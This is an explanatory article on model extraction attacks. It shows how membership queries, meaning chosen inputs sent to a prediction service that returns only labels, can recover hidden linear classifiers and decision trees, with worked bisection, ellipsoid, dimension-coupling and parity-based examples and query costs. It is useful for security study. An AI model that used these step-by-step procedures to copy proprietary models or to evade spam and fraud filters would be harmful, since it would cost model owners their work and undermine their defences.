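# How membership-query learning can be used to recover a hidden model

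## What a membership query is and how it becomes an attack

A membership query is a request for the label of one input that the learner has chosen or made up. The name comes from computational learning theory, where the target is often a set, such as the valid strings of a language, and the learner asks whether a given item belongs to it. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied membership queries alongside several other kinds of questions a learner might ask a teacher, including equivalence queries, in which the learner asks whether a hypothesis is exactly right. When the target is a classifier f, which sorts inputs into classes, the learner picks an input x and receives f(x).

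Companies now answer such queries for a fee. A firm trains a model to score loan applications or catch spam, keeps its internals secret, and lets customers send inputs over the internet. The firm is the model owner and its classifier is the hidden model. Using the answers to build an exact or close copy is called model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave the first demonstrations against commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They listed three likely motives: to avoid the charge per query, to learn something about private training data, and to find inputs that get past a spam or fraud filter.

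The services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked returned each predicted class with a confidence value, the probability the model assigned to that class. This made some models very easy to copy. A logistic regression on d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each confidence value gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 queries are enough. The researchers copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. If the owner withholds the confidence values, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues observed that this label-only access is the membership-query setting of learning theory. Their label-only attacks still worked, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

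In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens of output from American language models to train their own. These extraction campaigns collect whole texts and aim to reproduce a model's capabilities rather than copy it exactly, so the theory of membership queries applies to them only loosely.

Despite the similar name, membership queries are unrelated to membership inference. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines membership inference as an attack that determines whether a particular record was part of a model's training data, for instance whether a certain patient took part in a study of a rare disease. Both kinds of attacker may send inputs to the same service, but an extractor tries to recover the function the model computes. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record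 can affect the result, by definition bounds how well membership inference can work. NIST notes that differential privacy gives no guarantee against extraction because it protects the data, not the model.

### Random examples, pools and invented inputs

Nobody can recover a function f without assuming something about it, because any finite set of answers is compatible with any behaviour on the remaining inputs. Learning theory therefore assumes that f belongs to a hypothesis class, a set of candidate functions such as all linear classifiers, and each answer rules out some candidates. How quickly the candidates are ruled out depends on who chooses the inputs. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes three arrangements. A passive learner receives random inputs from some distribution, already labelled. A pool-based active learner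 has a collection of unlabelled inputs from that distribution and chooses which labels to ask for. Under query synthesis, the learner can ask about any input, including one that would never occur in practice, and can base each choice on all the answers so far.

The standard illustration is a threshold on a line. Suppose a lender scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and approves those whose score exceeds a secret cutoff θ. Real scores are spread evenly over the range, and the attacker wants a copy of this rule that disagrees with the lender on at most a fraction ε = 0.001 of applicants.

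A passive learner sees random applicants and their outcomes, and sets its own cutoff at the lowest approved score it has seen. This cutoff is off by more than ε only if no example fell within ε above the true cutoff θ, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ after n examples. With ε = 0.001, the chance of failure is still about 37% after 1,000 examples, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000. Nearly all of these examples are wasted because they fall far from the cutoff, where the labels are predictable.

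An attacker who can invent applicants does much better by bisection. If θ is 0.3, an application with score 0.5 is approved, so the cutoff lies below 0.5. A score of 0.25 fails, 0.375 passes and 0.3125 passes, so after four queries the cutoff must lie between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, so narrowing it to width ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up, which is ten for ε = 0.001. Reducing ε to one in a million multiplies the number of examples a passive learner needs by a thousand, while the bisecting attacker needs ten more queries.

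A pool would serve almost as well here. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes how to draw on the order of 1/ε unlabelled points, sort them, and run the binary search over them. With a pool of 3,000 applicants, that takes twelve labels, but an outsider may not have such a pool. For richer classes, learning from a pool can also take more labels than learning from membership queries, and it already does for straight-line boundaries in the plane.

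The freedom to invent inputs long seemed rather theoretical, because the labeller was usually a person and invented inputs can look like nonsense to people. Wang and Dughmi trace this objection to Angluin's paper and to work from 1992. A prediction service removes the difficulty because software returns a label for any well-formed input.

### From learner to attacker

Query complexity measures how many queries an attack needs. Let F be a hypothesis class and Err an error measure that gives the distance between a guess g and the hidden model f. A query-synthesis learner has query complexity q(ε, δ) if, for every f in F, it outputs after q(ε, δ) queries a function g with error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound must hold even if the owner chose the hardest model in F to learn, because δ covers only bad luck in the learner's own random choices. Bisection makes no random choices,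 so its query complexity for thresholds is about log₂(1/ε) for any δ.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, described extraction as a game, much as cryptographers do when they define security:

1. A server holds a function f from the class F. The attacker receives a description of F but not f.
2. The attacker sends inputs one at a time, up to a budget of q, and receives f(x) for each.
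3. The attacker hands in a function g, and wins if Err(g) is at most ε.

An attacker who wins with probability at least γ against every f in F has an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ. For example, the lender's customer who uses bisection has a 0.001-extraction attack of complexity 10 and confidence 1.

The paper's central observation follows almost immediately from these definitions. Any query-synthesis learner for F with query complexity q(ε, δ) yields an ε-extraction attack on F with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. The attacker runs the learner, and each time it requests a label, the attacker forwards the input to the server and returns the answer. When the learner stops, the attacker submits its output. The learner receives the same labels that a cooperative teacher would give, so it succeeds equally often. The learner must generate its own inputs, because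 a pool-based learner would need a stock of realistic data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted to assume nothing about what the attacker already has.

This involves no new algorithm, but it is useful because every upper bound that learning theorists have proved for query synthesis also limits how many queries an attacker needs, and some of those bounds are low. For a linear classifier on 64 features, the team's label-only attack took 900 queries to come within a distance of 0.0001 of the true boundary direction. At Amazon's rate of $0.0001 per query, that is nine cents. This result makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because the program stopped when it was close enough to the true answer, and a real attacker cannot measure that distance. The team also tried stopping once the learned model no longer changed, and reported similar query counts.

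The converse also holds. An attacker who can win the game against every f in F is by definition a learner for F, so a proof that no learner can succeed with few queries also proves that no attacker can under the rules of the game. Such proofs exist for only some kinds of model. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed for complete extraction is still unknown for many classes.

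### What the game takes for granted

The attacker is assumed to know the class F, but owners do not always disclose it. In 2016 Google did not specify which training algorithm its service used, and Amazon only partly documented how it processed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues worked out some of these details from queries, so secrecy about the class makes the attack harder but does not necessarily prevent it. If the attacker guesses the class wrong, however, the guarantee no longer holds. Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard the outcome as unclear when the attacker runs an algorithm for linear classifiers and the owner answers from a decision tree. The answers may be inconsistent with every candidate in the class, and a learner that discards inconsistent candidates after each answer can end up with none.

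Bisection also depends on the server returning correct labels, because one false label permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Other learners tolerate a good deal of noise, and an owner who wants to defend the model with false answers has to give them to honest customers too.

Finally, the game allows the attacker to submit any input, but many services accept a raw object, such as an email, and convert it into numerical features before the model sees it. Tramèr and colleagues call queries to such services indirect queries. An algorithm that works on the features may need to query a combination of values that no actual email produces, which the attacker cannot submit. An owner can also reject odd-looking inputs. The game also counts only queries, so an attack with a small q may still need an impractical amount of computing.

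### What counts as a close copy

The definition above leaves the choice of Err open. The most ambitious goal would be to recover the hidden model's parameters exactly. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is impossible for many neural networks. Some networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so queries cannot be used to distinguish the two versions. The strictest goal that makes sense is therefore functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible x.

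A weaker goal is agreement on most inputs, which requires specifying which inputs count. Dasgupta measures the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from the real data. Jagielski and colleagues call this kind of agreement fidelity, as distinct from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. A faithful copy reproduces the owner's mistakes, which an accurate copy may correct. An attacker who has no real data can use uniform error, the share of all possible inputs on which f and g differ, which Tramèr and colleagues estimated from 10,000 random inputs.

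For linear classifiers, the query-synthesis literature often uses geometric error instead. If a halfspace's boundary passes through the origin, a unit vector w perpendicular to that boundary determines the halfspace. If the copy has unit vector v, the geometric error is the length of w − v. This measure doesn't depend on a data distribution, so it suits an attacker who doesn't know one. If inputs point in every direction equally often, two classifiers whose boundaries are at an angle of α radians disagree on a fraction α/π of inputs. For small angles, α nearly equals the geometric error, so an error of 0.0001 means about three wrong labels in 100,000.

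A small geometric error rarely guarantees that a copy will be accurate on real inputs. Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's income in dollars and a repayment score between −1 and 1, ignores the income, and approves whenever the score is positive. Its vector is (0, 1). A copy with the vector (0.0001, 1), which has length 1 to within a rounding error, has a geometric error of 0.0001, as small as in the nine-cent attack. But for an applicant earning $50,000, the copy adds 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5 to the score. The total is at least 4, so the copy approves. It approves everyone who earns more than $10,000. If half of the real applicants have negative scores, the copy is wrong for half of all applicants. Rescaling the income first would fix this, but choosing the scale requires some knowledge of real applicants.

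The mismatch between geometric error and error in use can also favour the attacker. If all real inputs sit in two tight clusters, one far out on each side of the boundary, a copy's boundary can be tilted by 80 degrees and the copy will still classify every input as the original does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that there is often "no direct correlation" between the two kinds of error.

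Even bisection has this weakness. Ten queries narrow the lender's cutoff to an interval of width 0.001, but if a third of real applicants have scores inside that interval, the copy may misjudge all of them. Wang and Dughmi show the general problem, which is that a learner with no access to the data distribution can always face one that puts all its weight on inputs the learner did not query. They therefore give their learner unlabelled samples as well as letting it invent inputs, but the attacker in the extraction game has no such samples.

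The number of queries needed in practice depends on the class of model. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that attacks on neural networks succeed mostly because the attacker already holds realistic data. It estimates that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the real data for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. One attack that uses only invented images needs 20 million queries. Labelling the whole set by hand would cost about $2,400, so that attack saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012.

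Most of this does not apply to linear classifiers, and a small example from Shafran and colleagues shows why. If the boundary is a straight line through the origin, two data points determine it, and they can lie far outside the region where real inputs occur. If the owner puts one bend in the line on each side of that region, an attacker who does not know where the region lies has five parameters to find and needs at least six points. With more bends, the attacker has nine parameters to find and needs at least ten points, although the model's behaviour on real inputs has not changed.

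## Recovering a linear classifier from its labels

A linear classifier outputs yes for an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) when the weighted sum of its features, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, exceeds a threshold T. The inputs that get a yes form a halfspace, whose boundary is a straight line for two features, a plane for three, and the flat equivalent for more. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no output, so an attacker can recover them only up to a common scale.

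When a model's owner returns confidence values, each query gives the attacker one equation in the model's parameters. A label shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. Labels are enough to find a single cutoff by bisection, but with many features the attacker has to decide where to bisect. Researchers have found several ways to do so.

### Measuring each weight against one feature

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the earliest of the methods described here. Its attacker is a spammer who wants to get messages past a filter without changing them much, and who learns the filter's weights as a step towards that. The attacker starts with one input that gets a yes and one that gets a no, and can set each feature to any real number.

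Suppose a lender looks at income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and at years in the current job. The secret rule is to approve when 2 × income − 4 × debt + 0.5 × years is more than 6. The attacker knows that the lender approves the application (5, 0, 2) and rejects (1, 2, 0).

1. The attacker turns the approved application into the rejected one, changing one feature at a time and querying after each change. Here the first change is enough, because the lender rejects (1, 0, 2). That application differs from the approved one only in income, so income has a nonzero weight, and the weight is positive. The label has to flip somewhere along the way, so this step never takes more than d queries. The scale is arbitrary, so the attacker sets the weight of income to 1. On that scale the secret rule reads income − 2 × debt + 0.25 × years > 3.
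2. Keeping debt at 0 and years at 2, the attacker bisects income between 1 and 5 and finds the cutoff at 2.5.
3. The attacker lowers income by one unit from the cutoff. The application (1.5, 0, 2) now falls short of approval by 1.
4. The attacker changes one other feature at a time, in steps that double until the label flips, and then bisects. Approval begins at six years in the job. Four extra years make up a shortfall of 1, so the weight of years is 1/4. For debt, the label flips at −0.5, so the weight is −1/0.5 = −2.

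Any point on the boundary then gives the threshold, for example 2.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 3. The attacker needs query synthesis because the search along debt uses a value of minus $5,000, which no real customer reports.

If a feature has zero weight, the attacker could keep doubling the step forever without changing the label. Lowd and Meek therefore assume a known lower bound δ on the ratio between any two nonzero weights. The attacker first moves the feature by 1/δ in each direction and records a weight of zero if neither move changes the label.

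The bisections leave errors, but these can be kept small. If step 2 ends within ε/4 of the boundary, the shortfall in step 3 lies between 1 and 1 + ε/4. If step 4 then finds each flip to within a factor of 1 + ε/4, the combined error is a factor of less than 1 + ε, for any ε below 8. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that the attacker recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits needed to write down the classifier, and it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

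Small weights increase the number of queries needed. If a feature has a thousandth of the reference feature's weight, the attacker has to move it by 1,000 units to offset a one-unit change in the reference feature, which takes about ten doublings before bisection can start. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a query complexity on the order of d log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector.

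The method also depends on features that vary continuously. Many spam filters only register whether a word occurs, so an attacker cannot approach the boundary in small steps. Lowd and Meek prove that with yes/no features it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature ever affects the label, even for someone who knows the weights. Take three features with weights 3, 5 and 9, a fourth with weight 0.5, and a threshold of 12. The fourth feature changes the label only when the others add up to exactly 12, and the only combination that does is 3 + 9. With a threshold of 11, the fourth feature would never matter. With hundreds of weights, looking for such a combination is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

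### Halving the set of candidates

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, narrow down the whole weight vector w at once, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the weights one by one. They assume the boundary passes through the origin (T = 0) and scale w to length 1, so every candidate for w is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

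An attacker can make a model with a threshold T fit this assumption by treating −T as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The algorithm may then require an input in which this feature has some other value c, which the owner's service would not accept. The attacker can instead submit the whole input divided by c, which sets the extra feature back to 1. This reverses the label only if c is negative, so the attacker can infer the original input's label. If c is zero, the attacker must first replace it with a tiny number.

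Each query x divides the sphere in two along the plane through the origin perpendicular to x. If the owner answers yes, w·x is positive, so w lies on the same side of the plane as x, and the attacker discards the candidates on the other side. The candidates consistent with every answer so far make up the version space.

The ideal halving algorithm extends bisection directly:

1. Compute the version space.
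2. Measure its area on the sphere, and stop if it is small enough.
3. Find an input whose plane cuts that area exactly in half, query it, and start again.

A query whose plane halves the version space eliminates half of the remaining candidates, whichever label comes back. However, the version space is a patch on a high-dimensional sphere with up to one side per query, and finding a plane that halves it takes far too much computation to be practical.

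Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace the patch with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. The attacker looks for the largest ellipsoid that has its centre μ on the sphere and contains only points that agree with every past answer. A matrix S describes the shape, so that the ellipsoid consists of all points μ + Su with u of length at most 1. If the answer to a query x was y, written as +1 or −1, the whole ellipsoid agrees with it exactly when

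y(μ·x) ≥ |Sx|.

For an x of length 1, the left side is the distance from the centre to the cut, and the right side is how far the ellipsoid reaches in that direction. Finding the largest ellipsoid that meets these conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. To save time, the researchers used a simpler version in their tests that allows only ellipsoids whose axes line up with the features. For 100 features and 1,000 past queries, finding the ellipsoid took two seconds.

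The next query has to cut this ellipsoid in half, and any x perpendicular to μ does so. Each point μ + v in the ellipsoid has a mirror image μ − v, and because x·μ = 0, the two give opposite answers to x, so the query rules out exactly one of them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove this as a lemma. But with three or more features, the attacker has infinitely many such cuts to choose from, and some of them are bad.

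Suppose the remaining candidates form a small square patch of side s. If ten cuts each halve its width, they leave a strip of length s and width s/1024. The strip has about a thousandth of the original area, but the candidates at its two ends are as far apart as before, so the attacker's best guess may be hardly any better. If the attacker instead alternates between halving the width and halving the length, ten cuts leave a square of side s/32. This square has the same area as the strip, but all its candidates are within about s/23 of each other.

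So the attacker cuts the ellipsoid across its longest direction perpendicular to μ. The next query x is this direction, which maximizes |Sx|, and a routine eigenvector calculation finds it. If the columns of a matrix N form an orthonormal basis for the subspace perpendicular to μ, and α is the top eigenvector of NᵀS²N, then x = Nα.

In tests on random classifiers with d = 25, 50 and 75 features, the error after m queries was roughly exp(−m/2d). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 2d ln(1/ε) queries, which grows at the same rate as a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried uncertainty sampling, which picks a random input perpendicular to the current estimate and aims to halve the set of candidates without regard to the set's shape. For 25 features and an error of 0.0001, their own method needed less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty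 sampling.

The error rate was measured, and the lemma is too weak to prove it. The lemma covers only one cut through one ellipsoid. After each answer, the attacker fits a new ellipsoid, which may lie elsewhere in the version space and need not be half the size of the old one. The ellipsoid also lies inside the version space, so bounding how far the remaining candidates extend beyond it would require a further argument.

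In *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries*, Kelner (2020) proved a guarantee for a closely related method, which encloses the version space in a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. One query per feature gives the signs of the weights, which determine the first simplex. Each later query splits the simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge, and the attacker keeps the half that agrees with the answer. By a theorem from 1978, d such cuts shrink the longest edge to at most √3/2, or about 87%, of its length. Every remaining candidate is inside the simplex, so the candidates must get closer together too.

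Kelner's algorithm makes on the order of d(log d + log(1/ε)) queries. This bound holds on every run, but the constants are large. Kelner's formulas give about 5,600 queries for 64 features and a geometric error of 0.0001. An earlier membership-query algorithm for halfspaces also has a guaranteed bound and needs far fewer queries, although Kelner believed this one was the first.

### Splitting the problem into circles

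Chen, Hassani and Karbasi introduced the earlier algorithm, dimension coupling, in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016). They observed that the ideal halving algorithm is hard to run in many dimensions but easy in two, where the candidates lie on a circle and the version space is always an arc, which takes two numbers to store. They therefore split the d-dimensional problem into d − 1 searches on circles. Their algorithm also handles false answers, but when the owner answers truthfully, each search is plain bisection.

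The two-dimensional case can be worked by hand. Let the hidden classifier have weights (0.6, 0.8), so that it labels (a, b) positive when 0.6a + 0.8b is positive. The attacker wants to find the angle of the weight vector, which is 53.13°. The first query can be any input. Each later query is perpendicular to the midpoint of the arc of directions still possible, so its label shows which half of the arc contains the weight vector.

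| Query | Input | Answer | Remaining arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | yes | −90° to 90° |
| 2 | (0, 1) | yes | 0° to 90° |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | yes | 45° to 90° |
| 4 | (−0.92, 0.38) | no | 45° to 67.5° |
| 5 | (−0.83, 0.56) | no | 45° to 56.25° |
| 6 | (−0.77, 0.63) | yes | 50.625° to 56.25° |

Before query 3, for example, the remaining arc runs from 0° to 90°. Its midpoint is 45°, so the attacker queries the input at 135°. A yes means the weight vector is within 90° of that direction, which rules out everything below 45°.

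After six answers the attacker takes the midpoint of the arc, 53.44°, and returns the weights (0.596, 0.803). The true angle is 0.3° away, which is lucky because the arc is 5.6° wide and the midpoint could have been off by up to 2.8°.

In general, m answers leave an arc of 2π/2ᵐ radians, and its midpoint is within π/2ᵐ of the truth. The straight-line distance between two unit vectors is never longer than the arc between them, so log₂(π/ε) queries, rounded up, guarantee a geometric error of at most ε. Chen and colleagues state the same count. (Their appendix gives π/2ᵐ as the width of the arc, which is really half the width, but the count is correct for an attacker who returns the midpoint.)

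With a third feature, the hidden weights might be (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). The attacker sets the third feature to zero and searches over the first two. The label then depends on 0.48a + 0.64b, which is 0.8 times the earlier expression and so always has the same sign as it. The six queries get the same answers as before, and the attacker again finds (0.596, 0.803) as the direction of the weight vector's projection onto the plane of the first two features. The search gives the ratio of the first two weights but not their size relative to the third.

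To find that out, the attacker treats the result as a single direction, u = (0.596, 0.803, 0), and runs a second search using inputs that combine u with the third feature's axis, (0, 0, 1). Six more queries narrow the angle between u and the weight vector to between 33.75° and 39.375°. The midpoint, 36.56°, gives an estimate of 0.803u + 0.596(0, 0, 1) = (0.478, 0.645, 0.596). After twelve queries in total, the copy is about 0.007 away from the true weights.

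With d features, the attacker repeats this process. Each search replaces two directions with one, so after d − 1 searches a single direction is left, which is the copy. The attacker can merge the pairs in any order. If the classifier ignores both features in a pair, the search returns a meaningless direction, but a later search gives that direction a weight close to zero.

The errors of the separate searches add up. In the example, the second search had to use the slightly wrong u and could not correct the ratio between the first two weights. Chen and colleagues prove that a search with error at most η, where η ≤ 5/18, moves the best vector still reachable by at most 5η. About 2η of this comes from rescaling the vector to length 1, and 3η from the part of the weight vector that the wrong direction misses. After all the searches, the copied weight vector is within 5η(d − 1) of the true one.

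An attacker who wants a total error of ε therefore has to run each search to a precision of η = ε/(5(d − 1)). For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001:

- η = 0.0001/(5 × 63) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻⁷
- log₂(π/η) ≈ 23.2, so each search takes 24 queries
- 63 searches × 24 queries = 1,512 queries

At Amazon's 2019 price, that would have cost 15 cents. No choice of weights can make the attack fail or take longer, as long as the owner answers truthfully and the boundary passes through the origin.

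Chen and colleagues summarise their query complexity as O(d log(1/ε)) in the noise-free case. This omits a term in log d that comes from the accumulation of errors and makes the growth rate the same as Kelner's. At this size, the accumulation of errors raises the number of queries needed per search from 15 to 24.

Wang and Dughmi list dimension coupling, which assumes that the boundary passes through the origin, among the results that showed halfspaces can be learned quickly under additional assumptions. They credit a 2020 paper with a nearly optimal bound for labelling any finite set of points.

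### What the attacks needed in practice

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran these algorithms as extraction attacks in 2019. They trained linear classifiers on public datasets, let a program answer queries with labels only, and counted the queries. The nine-cent attack used the ellipsoid method on a set of handwritten digits. It took 900 queries, while the rule of thumb from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2d ln(1/ε), gives almost 1,200. The attack required about 50 lines of code and always finished in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

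So in the measurements, the ellipsoid method used well under 1,512 queries, the number guaranteed to be enough for dimension coupling. The guarantee is still useful, because an attacker running dimension coupling can stop after 24 queries per search and know that the copy is close enough without comparing it with the true weights.

The team also ran Lowd and Meek's algorithm and reported how many times more queries it used than dimension coupling needed for an error of 0.01. Dividing by that ratio gives the count for dimension coupling, which can be set against the guarantee for the same error:

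| Dataset | Features | Lowd and Meek: queries | Lowd and Meek: error reached | Dimension coupling: queries for error 0.01 | Dimension coupling: guaranteed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 189 | 0.071 | about 113 | 180 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 940 | 0.162 | about 295 | 464 |
| Digits | 64 | 1,879 | 0.665 | about 717 | 1,071 |

On all three datasets, dimension coupling needed roughly two thirds of the queries that its proof guarantees are enough. This is plausible, because the proof assumes that every search has the largest possible error and that all the errors are in the same direction.

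It is less clear which of the two newer methods needs fewer queries. In tests by Chen and colleagues with 25 and 50 features, dimension coupling reached lower errors than the ellipsoid method for the same number of queries and ran about a thousand times faster. The extraction experiments, however, suggest that the ellipsoid method needs fewer queries. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes between six and seven more halvings in each search, which would bring dimension coupling to about 1,100 queries on the digits, compared with 900 for the ellipsoid method. Either way, the difference is small and would hardly matter to an attacker at these prices.

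Lowd and Meek's algorithm performed worst. On the breast cancer data it used 970 queries according to the paper's text, or 940 according to its table, while the ellipsoid method used 400 and was over a thousand times more accurate. On the digits data, the Lowd and Meek algorithm's error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of 39° between the true boundary and the copy. A copy at that angle mislabels more than a fifth of inputs if they are spread evenly over all directions.

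That error is surprisingly large. The algorithm used 29 queries per weight, and each bisection step halves the remaining uncertainty, so the proved guarantee gives no reason to expect such a poor copy. The result may be due more to the tolerances chosen for the experiment than to the method. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm was not designed to minimise geometric error.

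Lowd and Meek's kind of accuracy is more useful in other cases. Dimension coupling and Kelner's method guarantee a small error relative to the whole weight vector, so their estimate of a very small weight can be several times too large or have the wrong sign. The lender's model ignores income, and this kind of error ruined the copy of it. Lowd and Meek's attacker would change the income by a large amount in both directions, see no change in the label, and record a weight of exactly zero.

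## Recovering decision trees and kernel classifiers

A decision tree classifies an input by testing its features, one test after another. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the label. The attacks on halfspaces depend on a single flat boundary, but a tree cuts the input space into many boxes. Bisecting between two inputs finds one wall of one box without showing how many other walls there are.

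### Writing a tree as a sum of parities

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour (1993) showed how to recover a decision tree with membership queries when all its features are yes/no. Their algorithm treats the label as a number, +1 or −1, and writes the tree as a weighted sum of simpler functions called parities, instead of searching for decision boundaries.

A parity counts how many features in a chosen subset equal 1, and outputs +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. With n features there are 2ⁿ parities, one for each subset. Every yes/no function of the features is a weighted sum of these parities in exactly one way. The weight of a parity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the function, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of the weights add up to 1.

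Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant has missed a payment (x₁), has other debts (x₂) and owns a home (x₃). The lender approves renters who have never missed a payment and homeowners who have no other debts. Let aᵢ be +1 if the answer to question i is no and −1 if it is yes. Approval (+1) then equals a₁ for renters and a₂ for homeowners, and both cases fit into one formula:

f = ½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₁a₃ − ½a₂a₃

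For a renter, a₃ = 1, so the two terms with a₂ cancel, leaving a₁. Four of the eight parities have weight ½ or −½, and the other four have weight zero.

Small trees always have few large weights. For a leaf k questions deep, the function that equals 1 on inputs that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of k factors of the form (1 ± aᵢ)/2. Multiplying it out gives 2ᵏ parities, each with a weight of size 1/2ᵏ, so the sizes add up to 1. The tree is the sum of these functions, each multiplied by its leaf's label. The weights of a tree with m leaves therefore have a total size of at most m, which *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) states as a lemma. So at most m/τ parities can have a weight of size τ or more. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ parities, but if the tree has 16 leaves, at most 5,120 of them have weights of size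 1/320 or more.

The attacker can ignore weights whose magnitude is below a threshold τ. Trevisan and Etesami (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 9*, set τ = ε/2m, where ε is the error the attacker will accept. The squares of the ignored weights add up to at most τm = ε/2, half the permitted error. The other half allows for errors in estimating the remaining weights.

### Finding the large weights

Estimating the weight of one parity is easy with random inputs, but the attacker cannot try all 2ⁿ. The algorithm instead decides feature by feature which ones belong to the subset. A prefix records these decisions for the first k features and leaves the others open. To measure the total squared weight of all parities that share a prefix, the attacker proceeds as follows:

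1. Choose random values z for the features after the first k.
2. Choose two independent random settings, y and y′, for the first k features, and query both (y, z) and (y′, z).
3. Multiply the two answers together, then multiply by the prefix's parity on y and by its parity on y′.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

For a fixed z, let c(z) be the average over y of the answer times the parity. Because y and y′ are independent, the average product for a pair is c(z)², which cannot be negative, so weights with opposite signs do not cancel. The average of c(z)² over z equals the total squared weight of all parities with the given prefix. The method needs chosen inputs because both members of a pair must share z. If z covers 40 features, two random inputs agree on all of them about once in a trillion pairs.

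In the lender's tree, take the prefix that includes x₁ and leaves out x₂. For renters, the answer is a₁, which is also the prefix's parity, so every pair contributes +1. For homeowners the answer is a₂, which is unrelated to a₁, and the contributions cancel out. The average is 0.5, the sum of the squared weights of a₁ and a₁a₃. The first two rounds of the search go like this:

| Prefix | Squared weight | Decision |
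|---|---|---|
| x₁ out | 0.5 | keep |
| x₁ in | 0.5 | keep |
| x₁ out, x₂ out | 0 | discard |
| x₁ out, x₂ in | 0.5 | keep |
| x₁ in, x₂ out | 0.5 | keep |
| x₁ in, x₂ in | 0 | discard |

Deciding whether to include x₃ then splits the two surviving prefixes into four single parities. The attacker estimates the weight of each, and the copy outputs the sign of their weighted sum. If every estimate is off by less than 0.25, the copy is right on all eight inputs. Querying every input would be simpler with three features, but it is impossible with 50. The list of prefixes stays short because the squared weights add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² prefixes in any round can have a squared weight of τ² or more.

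Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn the result into an extraction attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attack produces a copy that disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction ε of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. It needs only labels from the owner, and the number of queries is polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. For 16 leaves and an error of 10%, the threshold τ is 1/320. Detecting a squared weight of τ² in an average of +1s and −1s takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ pairs, or about ten billion for one prefix. An attacker who knows that no path has more than four questions also knows that every weight is a multiple of 1/16, and can therefore raise the threshold to 1/16, which reduces 1/τ⁴ to about 65,000.

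The guarantee also counts all combinations of bits equally, including meaningless ones. Services often encode a field with ten categories as ten bits, exactly one of which is 1. Only ten of the 1,024 combinations are valid, so a copy with 1% error could be wrong on every valid one.

The copy is a weighted vote of parities, so the attacker cannot read the owner's rules from it. But the algorithm can run against any yes/no function and, according to *Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm*, tolerates some noise. Tramèr and colleagues set the algorithm aside because it does not extend to more general trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that it does extend to features with several values and to trees that output numbers, but the attacker must first divide a numerical feature such as income into bands.

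### Following the paths of a commercial tree

Commercial services handle trees with numerical features, and some return a confidence value along with the label. The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues uses this value. It is the same everywhere in a leaf, so equation solving doesn't work, but the label and confidence together can identify the leaf.

The toy example is a tree that sorts objects by colour and size, which ranges from 0 to 100. A red object of size 50 reaches leaf 2. The attacker changes only the size and finds that size 0 leads to leaf 1 and size 100 to leaf 5. Bisection shows that the leaf changes at 40 and 60. The attacker then changes only the colour and finds that any colour except red leads to a different leaf. Leaf 2 therefore holds red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. The attacker repeats the process from each input that led to another leaf, until no unexplored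 leaves are left.

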